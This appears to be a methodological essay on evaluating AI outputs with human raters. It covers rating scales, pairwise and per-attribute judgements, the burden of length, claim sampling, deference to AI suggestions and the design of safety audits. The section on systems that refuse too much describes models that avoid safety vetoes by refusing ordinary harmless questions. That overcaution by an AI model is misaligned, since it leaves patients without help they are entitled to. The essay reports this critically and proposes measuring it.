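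Whole-number scales can also rank two systems in the wrong order, even with a single rater. Suppose someone values outputs on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. System A's two outputs are worth 2.0 and 4.0, an average of 3.0. System B's are worth 2.1 and 3.1, an average of 2.6. After rounding, A scores 2 and 4 while B scores 3 and 4, so the worse system wins by 3.5 to 3.0. This can happen only when the true averages are less than one point apart, which is common when a developer compares a new model with the previous one.

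The first problem goes away if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outputs and on the score for each. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest showing raters an example of both. They think this can work for translation, where the range of ideal outputs is narrow, but not for stories, which can be excellent in many different ways. Their argument may favour separate scores over an overall one, because it is easier to describe an answer that deserves the worst safety score, such as advice that could kill the patient, than the worst possible answer overall.

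They also object to the common practice of taking an unweighted average across attributes, because it assumes that every attribute matters equally. They recommend asking people directly which system they prefer, in addition to any questions about attributes.

To test their concerns, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers read five stories by a human writer and five by each of four sizes of GPT-3. In one version, the crowdworkers scored each story from 1 to 5. In the other, they estimated the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another. Based on earlier work, the researchers expected five results: each larger model should beat the next smaller one, the human should beat the smallest model, and people should be indifferent between the human and the largest. The percentage estimates matched all five expectations, and the averaged scores matched two.

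This is weaker support for overall judgements than it seems. The scores were overall ratings, so the experiment didn't test scoring each attribute separately. In two of the three missed results, the scores differed in the expected direction, but not significantly. The researchers say their tests had almost perfect power to detect differences of the size they observed, but tests with that much power would have found those two differences significant. The third miss counts more against the scores, because they favoured the largest model over the human writer where the researchers expected no difference.

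Pairwise choices avoid the problem of scales by discarding the size of each difference. This can be dangerous because, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, a system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically. Suppose System X scores 0.1 higher than System Y in 95 out of 100 comparisons and 3 lower in the other five, where it recommends a harmful dose. X wins 95% of the comparisons, but its average score is 0.055 lower than Y's.

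### Winning on most attributes can go in a circle

Some designers ask for a pairwise choice on each attribute and declare the output with the most wins the better one. This method needs no weights or shared scale, but it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a rater ranks three answers on three attributes.

| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
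| Clarity | C | A | B |

Suppose a rater compares three answers, A, B and C, on accuracy, clarity and safety. A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and safety, and C beats A on safety and clarity. Even though the rater hasn't made a mistake or changed their mind, whichever answer a developer picks, another is better on two of the three attributes.

A fixed weighted sum can't produce this circle, because it gives every answer a single number. If A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's. If answers get 3, 2 or 1 points by rank on each attribute, and the attributes are weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A scores 2.2, B scores 2.1 and C scores 1.7. With equal weights, all three tie at 2.

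The weights must stay fixed to prevent circular preferences. A rater who pays most attention to whichever attribute differs most in the current pair is changing the weights each time, and can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A panel can do the same even if each rater is perfectly consistent. If the three attributes are replaced with three raters, one who cares only about accuracy, one about safety and one about clarity, majority votes on the same answers produce the same circle. Averaging the raters' total scores would avoid this, but it brings back the question of whether they share a scale.

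Circles are probably not common. If three attributes rank three answers at random and independently, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 6%) are circular. Positive correlations between attributes make circles rarer. But they are easy to miss because the usual ways of ranking systems don't show them. In the example, each answer has one win and one loss, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even chance in every pair, even though each pair has a clear winner.

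### Marking errors in translations

Machine translation has the longest record of trying both approaches on computer-generated text. WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, used rankings until 2016. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recount that a 2007 study had found that annotators took longer and agreed less when scoring translations than when ranking them. In 2016 the organisers tried a single overall score from 0 to 100, found that it ordered the systems in much the same way, and adopted it the following year, partly because it also indicated how good each system was.

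The main alternative to a single score has been error-marking, under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator marks each error and assigns it a category and a severity, and a formula converts these marks into a score. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) gives the usual weights as 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A translation with one major error (5 penalty points) therefore ranks above one with six minor errors (6 points). If a major error counted 10, the second translation would rank higher, so translators could agree on every error and still disagree about which translation is better.

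*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) compared error-marking by professional translators with simpler rating methods, using Chinese–English and English–German translations from WMT 2020. Crowdworkers' scores correlated poorly with the professionals' error-marking and ranked the systems quite differently. Many automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowdworkers did.

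That comparison changed both the raters and the method. The change of raters alone could account for much of the difference, since crowdworkers seem to be more lenient. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites research covering 11 languages in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and made very few corrections. They may not have noticed subtle faults.

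A second finding separates the two explanations better. Professional translators who marked errors found a large gap between human and machine translations, while professionals who used simpler methods did not. Expertise can't explain that difference, so marking errors probably helped them notice faults that overall scores didn't reflect. This is fairly good evidence of improved validity, provided the human translations really were much better. The correlations are weaker evidence, because Freitag and colleagues used error-marking as the standard for judging the other methods. The translation systems also date from 2020, so we can infer little about the size of the gap for current ones.

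WMT has since moved towards a mixture of overall and detailed judgments. In 2024 it adopted error span annotation for its main task, in which raters first mark errors as major or minor and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. They don't have to sort errors into detailed categories, which saves time. No fixed formula determines the final score, so raters still decide how much weight to give each error.

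### Preference datasets and physicians' rubrics

In 2024 Nvidia released HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers that annotators scored from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia later added overall preferences between the same answers and trained reward models on each kind of data. Neither kind was clearly better, and the best model combined them. The separate scores provided more detail, since a developer can use them to see whether an answer was preferred for being correct or for being long. But the experiment can't show that scoring attributes separately makes judgements more valid, because a helpfulness score is itself close to an overall judgement.

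The agreement figures don't settle the question either. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a high weighted kappa for overall preferences, but comparing it with the agreement on single attributes in the earlier HelpSteer2 would be misleading, because the answers, annotators and scales all changed.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, divides the judgement into the most parts. A group of 262 physicians wrote a separate checklist for each of 5,000 health conversations. Each item carries positive points for something a good answer should include or negative points for something it should avoid. An AI model marks which items an answer meets. OpenAI found that the model agreed with physicians on these marks about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

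This is evidence about consistency on individual items. It doesn't show that physicians agree on which items belong in the checklist or how many points each deserves, and it doesn't test whether physicians would choose the answer with the higher total. The total can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a checklist has five desirable items worth 8 points each and one harmful statement worth −10. An answer that includes all six gets 30 points out of 40, or 75%. A safer answer that omits the harmful statement and two of the desirable items gets 24, or 60%. The harmful answer ranks higher even though the harm was marked correctly.

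## How the length of outputs changes the task

Scoring each attribute separately doesn't reduce the amount of text a rater has to read. A rater can score a 150-word answer on six attributes after one careful reading. But a long research report may contain hundreds of claims, and checking their accuracy could take days, so accuracy alone can take more work than all the other attributes together.

### Three effects of length

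Longer outputs give the rater more to read and remember. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, two 150-word answers take just over a minute, and two 2,000-word reports take almost 17 minutes. By the end of the second report, the rater has to recall details of the first or go back and look for them. The rater also has more chances to attach a detail to the wrong report, the kind of mix-up Oberauer found.

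A longer output also has more places where an attribute can vary. A report can be right in 97 claims and wrong in three, or cautious in one section and reckless in the next. To give it a single score for accuracy, the rater needs a rule for combining the claims. Suppose every claim has a 3% chance of being false. A rater who scores answers by their share of false claims would give 20-claim and 100-claim answers about the same score on average. A rater who rejects any answer containing a false claim would reject 46% of the 20-claim answers and 95% of the 100-claim answers.

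Finally, raters may treat length as a sign of quality. A long answer looks thorough even to someone who has read only half of it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, greater length was one of the two strongest predictors that people would prefer an answer. Raters are probably more tempted to use this shortcut when they have more to read.

Comparing short answers with long ones mixes all three effects, but a study designer can partly separate them. Padding an answer with repetition adds reading without adding claims. Asking raters to check one marked passage, either alone or inside the full report, keeps the claims the same and changes only the surrounding text.

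### The chance of meeting a false claim

Suppose 3 of the 100 claims in a report are false, and a rater has time to check 20 of them, chosen at random. The rater misses the problem only if all three false claims are among the 80 left unchecked. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore

1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98) = 0.49

| Claims checked, out of 100 | Chance of meeting a false claim if there is one | Chance if there are three |
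|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 27% |
| 20 | 20% | 49% |
| 50 | 50% | 88% |
| 80 | 80% | 99% |

This limit applies even to raters who never misjudge a claim, and it also lowers agreement between them. If two such raters each check 20 claims chosen independently at random, they will agree only half the time on whether the report contains a false claim, which is no better than chance.

The same thing happens in a pairwise comparison. Suppose a second report has six false claims out of 100. The rater checks 20 random claims in each report, chooses the report in which they found fewer false claims, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. They choose the more accurate report 68% of the time. If they later check a new random sample from the same pair, they repeat their choice only 56% of the time. None of this inconsistency comes from weighing attributes, because the rater is considering only accuracy.

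Real raters don't sample at random. They may read the opening closely and skim the rest, or check whatever looks odd. Checking what looks odd catches more false claims than random sampling if false claims tend to look odd, but a fluent model can state a false claim as smoothly as a true one.

### Seven attributes and long coding answers

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", which means judging a model informally by trying it on one's own tasks. The researchers rewrote standard coding problems to suit imagined users, such as a beginner who wants everything explained or an advanced developer who wants little more than the code. AI judges then compared two models' answers from each user's point of view. Six graduate students made the same kind of comparison as a check on the AI judges.

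The students chose the better answer, or a tie, on seven attributes: clarity, tone, fit with the user's workflow, mental effort, awareness of context, consistency with the user's role, and how human the answer seemed. They also gave an overall preference. The researchers told them not to judge correctness. Each student made 12 comparisons in about an hour. In interviews afterwards, several said they had skimmed parts of especially long answers and relied on rules of thumb.

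The students agreed about the overall preference 94% of the time on the original problems, with a mean kappa of 0.80. They agreed 40% of the time on the personalised problems, which were longer and tended to get longer answers. Kappa for those problems was −0.17, meaning agreement was slightly worse than chance.

The samples are too small to support much. There were 24 original items and 8 personalised ones, and most items went to only two students. The personalised kappa is an average over 15 pairs of students, who had 24 shared judgements in total, fewer than two per pair. Two items went to all six students, and judging from the totals, one of these probably supplied more than half of the 24 shared judgements. If six students split evenly on an item, 6 of their 15 pairs (40%) agree, so one divisive item could explain most of the drop.

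Length is only one possible cause. The students had to take the viewpoint of someone unlike themselves, and some found it hard to tell whether an answer met a technical request they didn't fully understand. They also judged for another person on the original problems, but the personalised problems spelled out many more of that person's wishes. Itzhak and colleagues call the personalised results inconclusive. They removed items with overly long answers beforehand, so the study can't show how raters cope with the longest ones.

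The students' ratings of separate attributes may be better evidence of how much they could weigh. Even on the original problems, they agreed on individual attributes only 55% of the time, or 79% when neither student chose a tie. They agreed on tone 98% of the time but on mental effort only 43%. Perhaps they based their overall preference on just one or two of the form's seven attributes, where they could see a clear difference, such as tone.

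### Specialists checking research reports

Agreement between raters can't show whether they catch errors in long texts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly, using research reports that AI systems write by searching the web and combining many sources. In a pilot, one report could contain hundreds of checkable claims, and a difficult claim could take hours to verify.

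The pilot annotators stayed focused for the first several claims but did worse as the session went on. Adding a second annotator helped less than the researchers expected. A second annotator whose speciality differed even slightly from the report's topic often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. The researchers observed both problems informally and give no figures. Bansak and colleagues saw little fatigue of this kind, but conjoint tables take far less time than technical claims.

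For the main study, Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students in fields such as control theory and public health. Each student wrote six research questions in areas where they had published, then picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers sampled 40 claims per report and mixed in hidden check items with known answers. They made most of these items by introducing an error into a real sentence, such as a reversed cause or a misattributed citation. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full payment depended on passing them. They got 60.8% of the check items right.

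The specialists, who had chosen the reports themselves, judged 87 of the 143 check items correctly. This doesn't show how accurate they are on ordinary claims, because 120 of the items contained a planted error, and someone who rejected every claim unread would have scored 84%. The specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true items they also got right, so they missed between about a quarter and a half.

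The researchers then had an AI agent check the same claims and give a verdict with its reasons. Where the verdict differed from the existing label, the specialist decided which had the better evidence. Over three of these audits, with progressively stronger agents, accuracy on the check items rose to 80.4%, then about 85%, and finally 90.9%. The table shows the results of the first audit.

| Specialist's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Number of check items | Specialist right after the audit |
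|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists got 80% of the items right after reviewing the agent's work, while the agent alone got 73%, so they weren't simply copying it. They kept their answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong. But the audit corrected none of the 16 mistakes that the specialist and the agent shared, and a process based on finding disagreements is unlikely to catch such mistakes.

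The study had no group that rechecked the claims without AI help, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time, especially since the same specialists returned to the same claims in later rounds.

Creating the full dataset took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim. On the main test set, the first check took 65.5% of the specialists' time and the three audits took the rest. If that split held for the whole dataset, the first check took about 17 minutes per claim and the audits added about 9. At that rate, one specialist would need about 28 hours to check a 100-claim report once.

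### Adjusting rankings for length

Some leaderboards try to correct for raters who use length as a sign of quality. They add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_B − V_A + βd)))

Here d measures how much longer B's answer is than A's, and β is the effect of that difference on the choice. The analyst estimates β from many comparisons, then sets d to zero to predict who would win if the answers were equally long.

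Suppose system B wins 60% of its comparisons with A, and its answers are longer by one unit of d. If β is 0.25, B would win about 54% at equal length. If β is 0.5, it would win only 48% and drop below A. So the ranking depends on the estimate of β. If B's answers are always longer by the same amount, the analyst has to estimate β from other comparisons in which the length difference varies.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied this approach to a leaderboard with an AI judge. One GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be brief or wordy. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, introduced a similar adjustment for length and formatting in 2024 and made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025. In Arena's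 2024 analysis, length influenced votes much more than headings, lists or bold type did.

These adjustments can't distinguish an answer that looks thorough from one that is thorough. If a model adds 40 words to warn patients with kidney disease about a painkiller, its answer becomes both longer and better. Voters who favor the answer for that warning also raise the estimate of β, so the adjustment removes part of the credit the model earned for it.

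The value of length also depends on the reader. In the main experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, GPT-5.1 often gave concise solutions, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B gave long explanations like a tutor's. The table shows how often the AI judges preferred GPT-5.1. A neutral rewrite changed the wording but not the request.

| Imagined user | Original problem | Neutral rewrite | Personalised problem |
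|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original problems, the AI judges overwhelmingly chose the wordier model for the beginner and the more concise one for the developer. When the problem itself asked for a beginner's explanation, GPT-5.1 usually won. This suggests that the judges valued the explanation rather than the length that came with it. Because the judges worked from descriptions of what each user wanted, the experiment is better evidence that the value of length can vary than of what real beginners prefer.

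A single length coefficient, β, can't represent voters with opposite preferences. If half the voters favour longer answers and half favour shorter ones equally strongly, the estimate of β will be close to zero. Adjusting for length will then change almost nothing, even though length influenced every vote.

Adjusting a ranking for length also doesn't help raters read the outputs. If they miss a false claim near the end of a long report, the adjustment won't reveal it.

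### Splitting the text into claims

A more direct remedy is to have people judge small pieces of the text. *LongEval* (Krishna et al., 2023) compared ways of rating whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. When annotators judged individual clauses instead of giving each summary one score, the standard deviation between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 in one comparison. Averaging over many clauses probably explains some of this drop.

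Krishna and colleagues also tested whether annotators could judge fewer clauses. Scores based on half of the judgements ranked the summaries much as the full set did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. Judging half the clauses saves work when the goal is to learn which system is more faithful on average, but a random half of the text will leave out a single dangerous sentence half the time.

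*DxHF* (2025), by Danqing Shi and colleagues, applied the idea to pairwise comparisons of AI answers. Their interface breaks each answer into claims, emphasises those most relevant to the conversation and links similar claims across the two answers. In a study with 160 crowdworkers, it improved accuracy by an average of 5%, with a larger benefit when people were less certain, but added an average of 18 seconds per comparison. Ranking 40 outputs takes 400 comparisons under the advice from Kinnear and colleagues, so the interface would add two hours. The extra time seems reasonable if errors have serious consequences, but the gain in accuracy is modest.

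Splitting an output into claims works best for attributes that belong to individual claims, such as accuracy. A missing warning won't appear in a list of claims, so the rater still has to think about the whole answer to judge completeness. Two claims several pages apart can also contradict each other even if each seems reasonable on its own.

Someone also has to split the output into claims, and a claim can lose its meaning without its context. A rater can't check "The effect disappeared in older patients" without knowing which effect and which patients. For this reason, Huang and colleagues had people judge whole sentences with the full report available, and built an interface that let them jump from a sentence to its place in the report. If any part of a sentence lacked support, the whole sentence failed. Judging whole sentences avoids errors from splitting them further, but this rule makes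 long sentences more likely to fail than short ones.

### Checking the riskiest claims first

When there isn't time to check every claim, a designer can choose which ones to check. Huang and colleagues rated each claim's importance from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the report's main argument would collapse without it. In one example of their scheme, 40% of the sample comes from the most important claims, 35% from the next level, 20% from the middle and 5% from minor context, with irrelevant claims left out. Within each level, claims that an AI checker marks as unsupported are more likely to enter the sample. If w_j is the weight of claim j, its chance of selection on the first draw is

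w_j / (sum of the weights of all claims at that level)

Suppose one level has 20 claims and the checker has flagged 5 of them. If flagged claims weigh 3 and the others weigh 1, half of the first draws will go to flagged claims, although they make up a quarter of the total.

Suppose an AI checker flags 10 claims in the earlier example, where three of the report's 100 claims are false and the rater can check 20. The checker catches each false claim with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. If the rater checks all 10 flagged claims and 10 random others, the chance that the rater checks at least one false claim rises from 49% to about 96%.

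Using the checker can be worse than random sampling if it can't recognise the kind of error involved. Suppose all three false claims repeat a mistake from the same unreliable source, and the checker treats that source as reliable. The rater then uses half of the available checks on harmless claims, and the chance of finding a false claim falls to 30%, compared with 49% from random sampling. Keeping some random checks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

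A risk-based sample also exaggerates how often claims are false. In the example with 20 claims, suppose that 40% of flagged claims and 4% of the others are false. A sample split equally between the two groups would contain 22% false claims, but the true rate is 13%. The analyst has to weight each group by its share of all claims before reporting a rate. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that 27% of the claims in their test set, excluding planted errors, lacked support. They had deliberately chosen important and risky claims, so the figure for whole reports is probably lower.

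### AI suggestions and deference

A designer can also show raters an AI system's verdict before they decide. This often raises agreement, but the raters may agree because they are all following the same suggestion.

Suppose two raters each judge 70% of yes-or-no items correctly, with independent errors. They will agree on 58% of the items. If they are then shown suggestions that are also right 70% of the time, and each rater copies the suggestion on a random 60% of the items, they will agree on 73% of the items, but each will still be right on only 70%. A majority vote also becomes less useful, because some of the raters' errors now come from the same suggestions.

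*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested deference to AI suggestions in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people read each excerpt and decided which of 20 themes it mentioned. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

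| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

People who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on simple comprehension checks. They also took longer, possibly because they had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

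The suggestions also changed the apparent results. A majority of raters assigned the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with text suggestions. Someone using the labels to learn why people chose vaccination would have reached a different conclusion about what mattered to that community.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to grade GPT-4 by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its text suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the human labels.

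The excerpts averaged only 592 characters, so this experiment doesn't show what happens with long texts. The themes were also subjective, and some people may have changed their minds because GPT-4's suggestions included something they had missed. Without known answers, we can't tell helpful suggestions from harmful ones.

*Decoding Instructional Dialogue* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) found a similar jump in a smaller comparison. Two trained coders labelled messages between teachers and an AI tool, first independently and then by checking labels from the AI model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

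| Kappa | Working independently | Checking Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two coders, on teachers' requests | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Between the two coders, on AI responses | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Between coders and Claude, on teachers' requests | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Between coders and Claude, on AI responses | 0.34 | 0.87 |

The coders' agreement rose most on the AI responses, some of which were long documents such as lesson plans. That fits the idea that people rely more on suggestions when the text is harder to judge. But Liu and colleagues attribute the low initial agreement to responses whose teaching purpose was unclear. They also had no verified answers against which to check whether the higher agreement meant better labels.

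The check items in *DeepFact* do have known answers, and on those items the specialists mostly accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. Several differences could explain why they did better than we might expect from the other two studies. They knew the subject, the agent gave reasons for its verdicts, and the researchers warned them that both the agent and their own earlier labels contained mistakes. They had also recorded their own verdicts before seeing the agent's. None of the three studies varied these features separately, so we can't tell which matters most. Having raters decide before they see a suggestion seems like a sensible protection against deference, but it gives up much of the time that suggestions might save. In *DeepFact*, the independent check took nearly two-thirds of the specialists' time.

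## Designing a safety audit that human reviewers can carry out

An auditor wants to know whether an AI system gives dangerous outputs and how often, so the reviewers look for the few terrible ones. In a preference study, those few outputs hardly change the result because researchers average many verdicts.

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 medical questions, and reviewers score every answer from 1 to 5 for safety. System P gets 990 fives and ten ones. System Q gets 800 fives and 200 fours. P has the higher average, 4.96 to 4.80, but it gave dangerous advice ten times and Q never did. If P answered a million questions a day at that rate, it would give 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

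Reviewers' mistakes also matter more in an audit than in a preference study, where random errors partly cancel out. If reviewers miss a dangerous answer during an audit, it stays in the system, and reading the other 999 answers carefully doesn't make up for it.

### The veto rule

Under a veto rule, an auditor rejects any output that scores below a minimum on a chosen attribute, however well it scores on the others. Of the two painkiller answers, B won on the weighted sum, 4.05 to 3.95. But B scored only 3 for safety, so an auditor who requires at least 4 rejects it and accepts A, which scored 5. The weighted sum can still rank the outputs that pass.

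Answer A gets some of the pharmacology wrong and scored 3 for accuracy, so an auditor who also required a 4 for accuracy would reject both answers. The form therefore has to let reviewers fail both outputs, which a forced choice does not allow.

Giving safety a very large weight is a poor substitute for a veto. The other attributes could each favour the less safe answer by up to four points, so an answer that leads by one point on safety is sure to win only if safety's weight w is greater than 4(1 − w), which requires w to be above 0.80. With a weight that large, a useless answer that scored 5 for safety would also beat an excellent one that scored 4, even though both are safe enough.

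Each veto also gives reviewers another chance to reject a good output by mistake. If they wrongly fail 5% of good outputs on each veto question, and these errors are independent, they will reject 14% of good outputs with three vetoes and 26% with six. It makes sense to reserve vetoes for failures that could seriously hurt someone.

### Systems that refuse too much

A system can avoid a safety veto by refusing to answer, so a developer who trains a model to pass the audit may end up with one that refuses to answer patients' ordinary questions. Refusals rose sharply when Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious.

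The usual way to keep a safety audit from rewarding needless refusals is to score helpfulness separately and set a minimum for that too. The auditor can include harmless questions that sound risky, such as how many painkillers an adult can safely take in a day, and count how often the system refuses them. One system might give dangerous answers to 0.1% of questions and refuse 3% of the harmless ones, while another gives no dangerous answers but refuses 40% of the harmless ones. Separate scores don't settle which system is better, but they show the people who commissioned the audit the tradeoff between dangerous answers and needless refusals.

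Reviewers shouldn't automatically give a refusal full marks for safety. A patient who asks whether two tablets are safe to take together and gets no answer may take both anyway. A refusal that tells the patient to ask a pharmacist first is safer than one that only declines to help.

### Two reviewers and the defects they both miss

Two reviewers can agree almost perfectly and still miss many dangerous outputs. Suppose they independently read the same 1,000 outputs and each flags 20 as dangerous, with 10 flagged by both.

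| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer passes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 outputs, or 98%. Two people who each flagged 2% at random would agree 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.1%, of the time, so

κ = (0.9800 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

Nearly all of the 98% agreement comes from outputs that both reviewers passed. If they had never flagged the same output, they would still have agreed on 96% of the outputs.

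The overlap is more useful for estimating what they missed. The second reviewer flagged 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of the defects. Since the second reviewer found 20, there should be about 40 in total. If n_1 and n_2 are the numbers each reviewer flagged and m is the number that both flagged, the estimate is

N = n_1 × n_2 / m = 20 × 20 / 10 = 40

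Together the reviewers found 30 defects, so about 10 more probably remain among the 970 outputs that both passed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting the marked fish in the next catch. The estimate here is rough because the reviewers had only 10 flagged outputs in common, and the total number of defects could be anywhere from the low 30s to the high 50s.

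This calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently, that each defect is equally easy to find and that every flag is correct. Suppose that 20 of the 40 defects are obvious and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other 20 are subtle and each reviewer finds 10%. Each reviewer still flags 20, but both flag the same 16 or so, and the formula gives about 24 defects instead of 40. They have found about 24 between them, so they would wrongly conclude that they had missed almost nothing.

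Deference causes the same error. If the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's list and copies five more flags from it, agreement rises to 98.5% and the estimate falls to 33. The number of defects they appear to have missed drops from ten to three, although nobody has found a new one. Reviewers with different expertise can produce the opposite error. If one mostly notices wrong doses and the other mostly notices missing warnings, they will share few flags and the estimate will be too high.

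False flags also inflate the estimate, unless both reviewers make the same ones. If five of each reviewer's ten unshared flags are wrong, each has found 15 real defects, and the estimate drops to 15 × 15 / 10, or about 23. Someone therefore has to check the flags before the formula is used.

### Kappa when defects are rare

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance when most outputs pass, but its value depends heavily on how common defects are. The table shows this for two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of defects and wrongly flag 1% of good outputs.

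| Share of outputs with a defect | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.8% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 97.2% | 0.73 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.42 |
| 0.2% | 98.0% | 0.14 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. Kappa falls because false flags, which the two reviewers rarely share, start to outnumber the real defects. An auditor who required a kappa of at least 0.6 would accept these reviewers when they review a poor system and reject them when they review a good one. The auditor learns more from the share of real defects each reviewer catches and the share of good outputs each wrongly flags, but needs some outputs with known answers to measure them.

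### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no defects. If the true defect rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

That assumes reviewers notice every defect. If they catch only 70%, the formula becomes (1 − 0.7p)^300, and the limit rises to 1.4%.

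| Random outputs with no defect found | Limit if reviewers catch all defects | Limit if they catch 70% | Limit if they catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.43% | 0.60% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.20% |

If a system answers a million questions a day, finding no dangerous answers in a sample of 3,000 doesn't rule out nearly 1,000 dangerous answers a day. Human review alone is therefore a weak way to show that very rare dangers are absent.

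The limits apply only to outputs drawn at random from the kind of use the auditor wants to describe. Auditors also try to provoke failures, which finds them more efficiently but doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use. Auditors can use both kinds of sample, as long as they report the results separately.

### Writing the form

The first step in the audit itself is to write down what counts as a failure. Howcroft and colleagues found that names such as "fluency" covered several different qualities, and "safety" is at least as vague. A definition for the painkiller question might be: "The answer fails if a patient who followed it could take a combination that needs medical supervision, and the answer doesn't tell them to ask a professional." Reviewers can apply that more consistently than a general request to judge safety.

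The auditor also has to decide how many questions reviewers should answer each time they read an output. Any single number would be hard to defend, but the evidence favours splitting a long form. Scoring attributes separately improved agreement on overall quality in the study by Novikova and colleagues and reduced halo among Sunkavalli's AI judges. The drawback is that reviewers have to reread the outputs. At 240 words a minute, one extra pass through 1,000 outputs of 240 words takes almost 17 hours.

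A reasonable compromise is for reviewers to answer only the veto questions in the first pass, for every output. They can score helpfulness later on a random sample, because it is measured as an average. If the system refuses 10% of harmless questions, reviewers can estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points from a sample of 300 such questions.

Some researchers ask reviewers to score far more attributes at once. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) studied how five AI models respond to people who want counselling. By "cognitive atrophy" they mean a pattern of the model taking over thinking and coping that users could do for themselves. Reviewers scored five attributes of each user message, then ten graded attributes and five yes-or-no flags for each response. They also highlighted the words that justified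 their scores so that others could check the scoring.

The main scoring took 163 hours for 4,924 judgements of responses, or about two minutes per response. That is roughly eight seconds for each of the 15 scores, including the reading and highlighting. Pairs of reviewers gave matching scores 75.6% of the time on average, ranging from 68.3% to 80.0%. Trained people can evidently complete a long form with moderate agreement, but we can't tell from this study whether the length made their judgements worse, because no group used a shorter form.

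The 75.6% agreement also depends on a relaxed definition of a match. For six attributes, Badawi and colleagues treated two neighbouring scores as the same, and when they required identical scores, agreement fell to 69.3%. Merging scores is harmless when no decision depends on the difference between them, but a veto that requires a 4 for safety depends on telling a 3 from a 4. An auditor should therefore measure agreement on whether the safety score reaches 4.

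Their form also scored whether a response tried to fix the user's problem, with 0 for no recommendation, 1 for an inappropriate one and 2 for an appropriate one. The researchers later merged 1 and 2 because good advice can take over a user's thinking even more effectively than bad advice. Testing a form on a few outputs before the audit can reveal scales like this one, whose order doesn't match the decision.

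### Training reviewers

Three clinical experts wrote the manual for the counselling study, and seven graduate students in clinical psychology learned to apply it. The students scored responses to ten user messages, split between two rounds, and discussed their disagreements in a workshop between the rounds. The experts' agreed scores for the same material served as the standard.

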